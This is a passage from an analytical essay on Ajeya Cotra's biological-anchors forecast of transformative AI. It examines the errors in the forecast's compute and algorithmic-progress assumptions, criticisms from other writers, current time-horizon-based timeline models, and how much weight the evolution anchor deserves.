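According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for companies training each model for longer. Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Alexander took his growth figures from Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update*.

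He adds that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure may be unreliable, because he also gives it as the actual growth in physical computing. Crox puts Davidson's expected growth at 2.5-fold a year and actual growth at about 12-fold. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of a little over twofold a year, so 2.5 is probably closer than 3.6 to the rate her median depended on.

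Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that doesn't exist yet.

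Cotra's reduction of the study's figure from 68% to 30% accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. The gap between 68% and 200% accounts for the rest, so her estimate would have been much too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, whereas the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

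Over six years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms about five times as efficient, while 200% makes them about 730 times as efficient. This difference alone makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about 150, apart from any errors in its assumptions about the brain.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly said that she had put most of her effort into the computing requirement, so it was unsurprising that others would disagree with her about all three trends.

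### How much of the error was biological

A rough calculation separates the biology from the trends. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is at 3 × 10³⁴. That is a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing it takes

11.5 / log₁₀ g years

| Growth assumed | Factor per year | Gap closes |
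| --- | --- | --- |
| As Davidson expected | 2.5 | 2049 |
| The same, with algorithmic progress corrected | 5.8 | 2035 |
| Alexander's figure for what happened | 10.7 | 2031 |

The calculation ignores the other anchors and assumes that growth doesn't slow down. Still, its starting date is close to Cotra's median, and it reaches the early 2030s without changing the biological assumptions. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 14 years.

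The evolution anchor matters far less. Let P be Cotra's overall chance by some year, E the chance if the evolution anchor is right, and Q the chance if it is dropped and the other weights are scaled up to fill the space. Then

P = 0.1E + 0.9Q

and Q reaches 50% when P is 45% plus a tenth of E. Cotra's best-guess model had P at about 46% in 2050. If E was around 10% by then, the median without the evolution anchor is 2050 instead of 2052. Setting E at zero or 20% changes the answer by about half a year.

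Making the anchor larger hardly changes the forecast either. In a discussion under *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one participant called an increase of six orders of magnitude "a minor change to the bottom line". So anyone who rejected the whole forecast because of its nematodes was objecting to a part that moves the forecast date by about two years. The anchor has more influence on the probability by 2100, but with a weight of 10% it can't change that probability by more than ten percentage points.

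In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted several of the trends that Cotra had used. Substituting their median forecasts while keeping her biological assumptions lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%. They were more accurate than Cotra on algorithms, expecting the computing requirement to halve every 1.6 years. But they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was proportionally much closer.

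Crox's results suggest that the biological part of the forecast was too pessimistic. He started from Davidson's model, whose training requirement came from the same method as Cotra's, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He corrected the model's growth rates and replaced its requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with an estimate based on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, which led Crox to a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

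| Growth per year | Training requirement | AI can do every economic task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 |
| About 12-fold | 10³⁶ FLOP | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| About 12-fold | 2 × 10³² FLOP | Late 2028 |

Crox's overall date of 2030 is an average over optimistic, central and pessimistic scenarios. In *Takeoff speeds update* he attributes about half of the change to faster growth and the rest to the lower requirement. Correcting the growth rates alone brings Davidson's model to 2034, and reaching 2030 also requires replacing the biological estimate. Alexander's review gives the impression that correcting the growth rates was enough to reach 2030.

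That replacement is more debatable than the growth figures. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and allowed for anything from 1% to 10%. His most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has almost certainly failed.

The size of current models also suggests that the biological requirement was too high. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 300 trillion parameters. The largest networks now have a few trillion, around 1% as many, and they already do a day's skilled programming and settle open mathematical problems. In her formula, a network with 1% of the parameters needs 100 times less computing per second and about 40 times less feedback, so training it takes roughly 4,000 times less computing for the same horizon. This is close to Crox's reduction, which was a factor of 5,000. The match is partly luck, and these networks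 are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, but both figures suggest that copying the brain's size was a cautious assumption.

Effective compute has also begun to pass the smaller anchors. If the largest training runs of 2026 used between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP and algorithms are 730 times as efficient as in 2020, those runs were equivalent to about 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the measure Cotra used. That is well beyond the lifetime anchor and close to the short-horizon one, but AI has not yet had an effect like that of the industrial revolution. This makes the two smallest anchors less likely to be right, but doesn't rule them out, because the distributions around their medians are wide.

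Alexander does rule out the short-horizon anchor, for a different reason. He argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving towards tasks that take a day, yet human-level AI has not arrived. This mixes up two kinds of horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how long a model has to wait for feedback during training. She suggested that skills learned from a few minutes of experience might carry over to work lasting days. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do a day's work, that is some evidence for short effective horizons, but it isn't conclusive, because developers now also train models on longer problems where the feedback comes only at the end.

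### Criticisms of the whole forecast

Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about AI, argued that the elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors, which makes computing cheaper. If affordable computing keeps growing exponentially, it will eventually reach any finite requirement, however absurd. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before the trend ends.

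He is probably right about Moore's law. But Nostalgebraist had also complained that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers and spent her time on the wrong things. The complaint was almost an aside, but her assumption about algorithmic progress turned out to be the largest source of error in the forecast.

Marius Hobbhahn's criticism has held up best. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he argued that Cotra's 2020 report gave too little weight to early dates. He correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also found the genome anchor implausible, because he saw no good reason to translate bytes of DNA into parameters of a network. Cotra had doubts about this anchor too. She calculated that if a model a tenth the size of a mouse's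 brain could learn new video games as well as a person, training it would cost only about $2 million under this anchor, yet nobody had built one.

One of Hobbhahn's disagreements implied later dates. He expected the price of computing to fall more slowly than Cotra did, but in December 2023 he wrote that he had probably been wrong about this. By then his own median was 2030 or earlier.

His most useful point was that Cotra gave the computing requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for how fast computing prices fell and algorithms improved. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that she thought the uncertainty from everything outside the model was considerable but smaller. The wide spread in that one input made the forecast look cautious, but it gave a chance of only about 10% to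 the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely, because it allowed for almost no error in the price and algorithm trends.

In *A review of the bio anchors report*, by contrast, Jennifer Lin doubted that anyone knows which designs to search, a doubt that applies to the other anchors as well as evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt read her as saying that waiting for a new approach could add more than 30 years to the forecast. Since then, companies have kept improving the same family of designs by building larger models and changing how they train them. That makes a long delay less likely, but Lin could still be right about abilities that AI lacks.

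Readers of Alexander's review raised two further objections. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, looked at how Cotra had compared AI with the brain. Some of her reference points were dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Hardly any of these depended on how good AI algorithms were in 2020, so the same comparison made in 2000 or 2040 would have given nearly the same answer. (He quotes an adjustment of 2.5 orders of magnitude, while the July 2020 report uses one for the cost of running a model.)

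This is a serious problem for a model in which the date of the estimate matters. Cotra treated the result as the requirement with 2020 algorithms and reduced it from that year on. If the comparison belongs to no particular year, she could as easily have started the reductions in 2000, which at her rate of 30% a year would make the requirement 190 times smaller. The objection applies only to part of the calculation, however, because her estimate of how much data a network needs came from the neural networks of the time.

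A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the other objection, that social pressure may have settled the answer in advance. The commenter argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. This was an accusation of ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception. Alexander replied that looking into the forecast had made him believe this less, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress for her to use and nearly everything else was about right.

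The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had attributed them mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world. She also published the revision before ChatGPT made early dates much more respectable, which counts against the social explanation. This evidence cannot establish her motives, but the revision shows that she could keep the biological framework and still arrive at a median ten years earlier.

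## How evolution should enter today's timeline models

Cotra started from biology in 2020, but few forecasters do now. Most measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend, which was hardly possible when GPT-3 was the best system available. Evolution has almost disappeared from their models, though it still has a few uses.

### How forecasters work now

The most influential measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

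P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow tenfold a year, reaching about seven working weeks in November 2027 and more than a working year in November 2028.

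A system with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well.

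The growth rate of METR's AI time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, though current models are well past 30 minutes.

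Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she thought this guess was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

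The AI Futures Model uses such measurements to forecast dates. Its builders estimate the effective compute needed to produce an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They originally based this estimate on time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

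Timeline forecasts depend heavily on the choice of method. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026.

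The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, their model's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers became February 2027. A straight-line projection of the recent trend gave July. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

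None of these methods uses evolution. Evolution plays a small part in Davidson's compute-based model, because the original training requirement gave some weight to the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's Direct Approach also starts from a computing requirement, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that its upper limit comes from scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors shrink as developers train it with more computing. The Direct Approach thus replaces the evolution anchor with something engineers can measure.

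### Four uses of evolutionary evidence

Forecasters can treat the amount of computation evolution used as a soft upper limit on what engineers will need to build human-level AI. This was the best use of the estimate in 2020, when there was little other evidence about the requirement. This use is still legitimate, but scaling laws and the performance of existing systems are now better evidence. The limit's effect on a forecast also depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each smaller amount is.

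It is sensible to forecast physical and cognitive work separately. The long evolution of sight and movement might be a reason to do so, but the poor results of today's robots are a better one. Forecasters can also measure the differences between kinds of work directly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

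Such measurements show how long a delay to expect, which dates from the fossil record cannot. If AI's horizon in one kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach today's software horizon. That takes two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 11 years if it doubles every 20 months.

Evolutionary evidence is more useful as a reason to include sample efficiency in timeline models. Humans show that learning from few examples is possible. If researchers found a method that needed one-thousandth as much feedback, with the same compute for each piece, the compute requirement in Cotra's formula would also fall by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to about three years of recent growth in effective compute. But estimates of algorithmic progress already include gradual gains in sample efficiency, so a forecaster should add only gains beyond that trend.

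The brain need not be the limit, either. In AI training, a larger network should normally get more data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that if the same trade-off applied to brains, the ideal amount of experience would be roughly 10,000 times what a person gets in a lifetime. Natural selection couldn't provide lives that long, so a well-designed learner running on equally powerful hardware might do much better than a brain. This assumes that a rule for artificial networks also holds for brains, which nobody has shown. Timeline models should therefore give their sample-efficiency parameter a wide range and estimate it by comparing people and machines on new tasks, not from the age of the human species.

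The calendar analogy, "it took evolution so long", adds nothing. To convert evolution's time into engineers' time, a forecaster needs

engineers' time = evolution's time × f / s

where f is the share of evolution's work that engineers must repeat and s is how many times faster they work. Dobelli's million years depended almost entirely on his guess at s, and the age of life doesn't help anybody to choose either number.

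The time evolution took would be the same whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. The evolution anchor already includes this time, as 10¹⁶ seconds. Someone who gives that anchor some weight and then pushes the forecast date even later because evolution was slow counts that time twice.

### How far away 10⁴¹ FLOP is

Suppose that the largest training run of 2026 took 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, that counts as about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives, reaching 10⁴¹ takes

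11.1 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11 years

If algorithms stopped improving and only physical computing grew, at 3.6-fold a year, it would take 20 years.

The size of the largest training run to date is uncertain. The best published figure is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, the largest known run, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply suggests that the largest ones took more. A simple extrapolation of past growth gives 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

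| Largest run | With 2020 algorithms | Years to 10⁴¹ at 10.7-fold | Years at 3.6-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 11.1 | 20.6 |
| 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| 10²⁸ | 7 × 10³⁰ | 9.9 | 18.2 |

A hundredfold error in the run size changes the faster answer by only two years. Anthropic's statement matters more as evidence that algorithms may be improving faster than threefold a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is only about five times what GPT-4 took in 2023, so most of the improvement since then in models of that size must have come from better methods and data.

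These numbers are estimates of when effective compute would reach a soft upper limit if it kept growing at a constant rate, which it almost certainly won't. They are not forecasts of human-level AI. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by only about five orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they have already provided almost three of those five orders of magnitude and would provide the rest by about 2031. After that, all further progress toward the anchor would have to come from physical compute. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to grow two-billion-fold to reach 10³⁶ FLOP, which would take about 17 years at 3.6-fold a year.

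That much physical growth isn't plausible. Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10³⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ joules, about 9,000 years of the world's current electricity generation. Chips a hundred times as efficient would still need about 90 years' worth. The cost is implausible too. If the starting run cost $400 million, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, then after 17 years the run would cost about $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times the world economy's current annual output.

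Growth will probably slow long before then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth in new AI computing capacity at about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer ones don't make economic sense.

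### Spreading belief over the orders of magnitude

A forecaster who uses 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit still has to decide how likely each smaller amount is. Suppose the forecaster knows only that human-level AI takes more computing than one brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and no more than evolution did. A simple rule is to spread probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between these limits, which gives each 1/17, or 5.9%.

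If effective compute has reached 10³⁰ without producing human-level AI, the forecaster can rule out the lowest six orders of magnitude. The probabilities of the remaining 11 must add up to 100%, so each rises to 9.1%. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the next order takes about a year. If it also passes without success, each of the other ten rises to 10%. Every year of failure makes success in the following year more likely, but moves the median date about six months later.

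The next table shows what happens when the upper limit changes. It assumes constant 10.7-fold growth, so the dates are useful only for comparison.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Chance for each remaining order | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10⁴⁰ (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 9.7% | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | 9.1% | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 10⁴⁵ (Erdil) | 6.7% | 7.3 | 13.1 |
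| 10⁶⁰ (every atom) | 3.3% | 14.6 | 26.2 |

The last row shows a problem with the rule. Counting the atoms in animals' guts delays the predicted arrival of human-level AI by nine years, although it doesn't change what engineers have to do. A defender can reply that an even spread is reasonable for someone who knows only the limits. The compute one method needs is often a rough guide to how much another needs, and researchers have often cut enormous calculations by ten orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence, but forecasters in 2026 have plenty of other evidence.

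The evolution anchor has much less influence if it gets a small weight of its own. Suppose that a forecaster puts 10% on a requirement of exactly 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the other 90% evenly between 10²⁴ and 10³⁸, the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor. Removing everything below 10³⁰ eliminates six of those 14 orders but leaves the evolution anchor untouched. Its share therefore rises:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 8/14) ≈ 16%

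| Weight at the start | Weight now | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16% | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| 3% | 5% | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 0% | 0% | 3.9 | 7.0 |

Removing the evolution anchor moves the median by about nine months and the 90% date by almost four years. Raising the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁵ while keeping its 10% weight doesn't change the median, but it pushes the 90% date back by four years. The anchor therefore matters almost entirely to people who care about the late tail, such as those deciding whether to fund research that will take 15 years.

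The rise from 10% to 16% is misleading, though, because the calculation uses only the fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived and ignores what current systems can do. If human-level AI needed 10⁴¹ FLOP, it would be surprising for systems at 10³⁰ to prove famous theorems and do several days of skilled programming. If a forecaster considers these abilities ten times less likely under the evolution anchor than under the alternatives, the anchor's probability falls from 16% to about 2%.

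### Whether to keep the anchor

Some recent tests of AI models are much better evidence for keeping some weight on long timelines than the age of life is. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that AI models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

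Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would mean a delay of only about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, and if that continues, the delay could be very long.

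A shortage of computing power could also stall progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards earlier dates after the Anthropic assessment. He reasoned that researchers had already roughly doubled their pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the view that such a shortage would prevent any speed-up. He still thinks a shortage could slow researchers later, especially if many of the best algorithms work only at larger scales that nobody has tried.

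These are good reasons for a late tail, but none of them supports a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP. If judgement improves slowly because nobody can score it automatically, more computing may not help much. A forecaster who expresses that worry through the evolution anchor implies that human-level AI will arrive once computers are powerful enough, on a date derived from the number of worms in the soil. Forecasters would do better to drop the anchor and give an explicit probability that current methods lack something important. That probability should probably be well above the 2% left for the anchor, because the evidence from judgement and real work is stronger than the evidence for 10⁴¹ FLOP.

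Several observations would justify reducing it. METR's staff could start using AI-designed evaluations, or a model could meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. Time horizons in everyday work at OpenAI and Google could begin to double as quickly as those on METR's tasks. A model that learned a job over several months, as a new employee does, would remove one of the main remaining reasons to expect a long delay.

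Forecasters who expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 should adopt later dates if, at the end of 2028, computing and benchmark scores have grown as expected but companies still depend on those researchers. They should also do so if time horizons on checkable tasks grow another hundredfold while judgement hardly improves. Only much larger training runs could provide evidence for the evolution anchor itself. At the recent pace, effective compute would reach 10³⁵ FLOP around 2031. If AI still fell well short of people on many cognitive tasks with that much compute, the highest estimates would deserve serious weight again.
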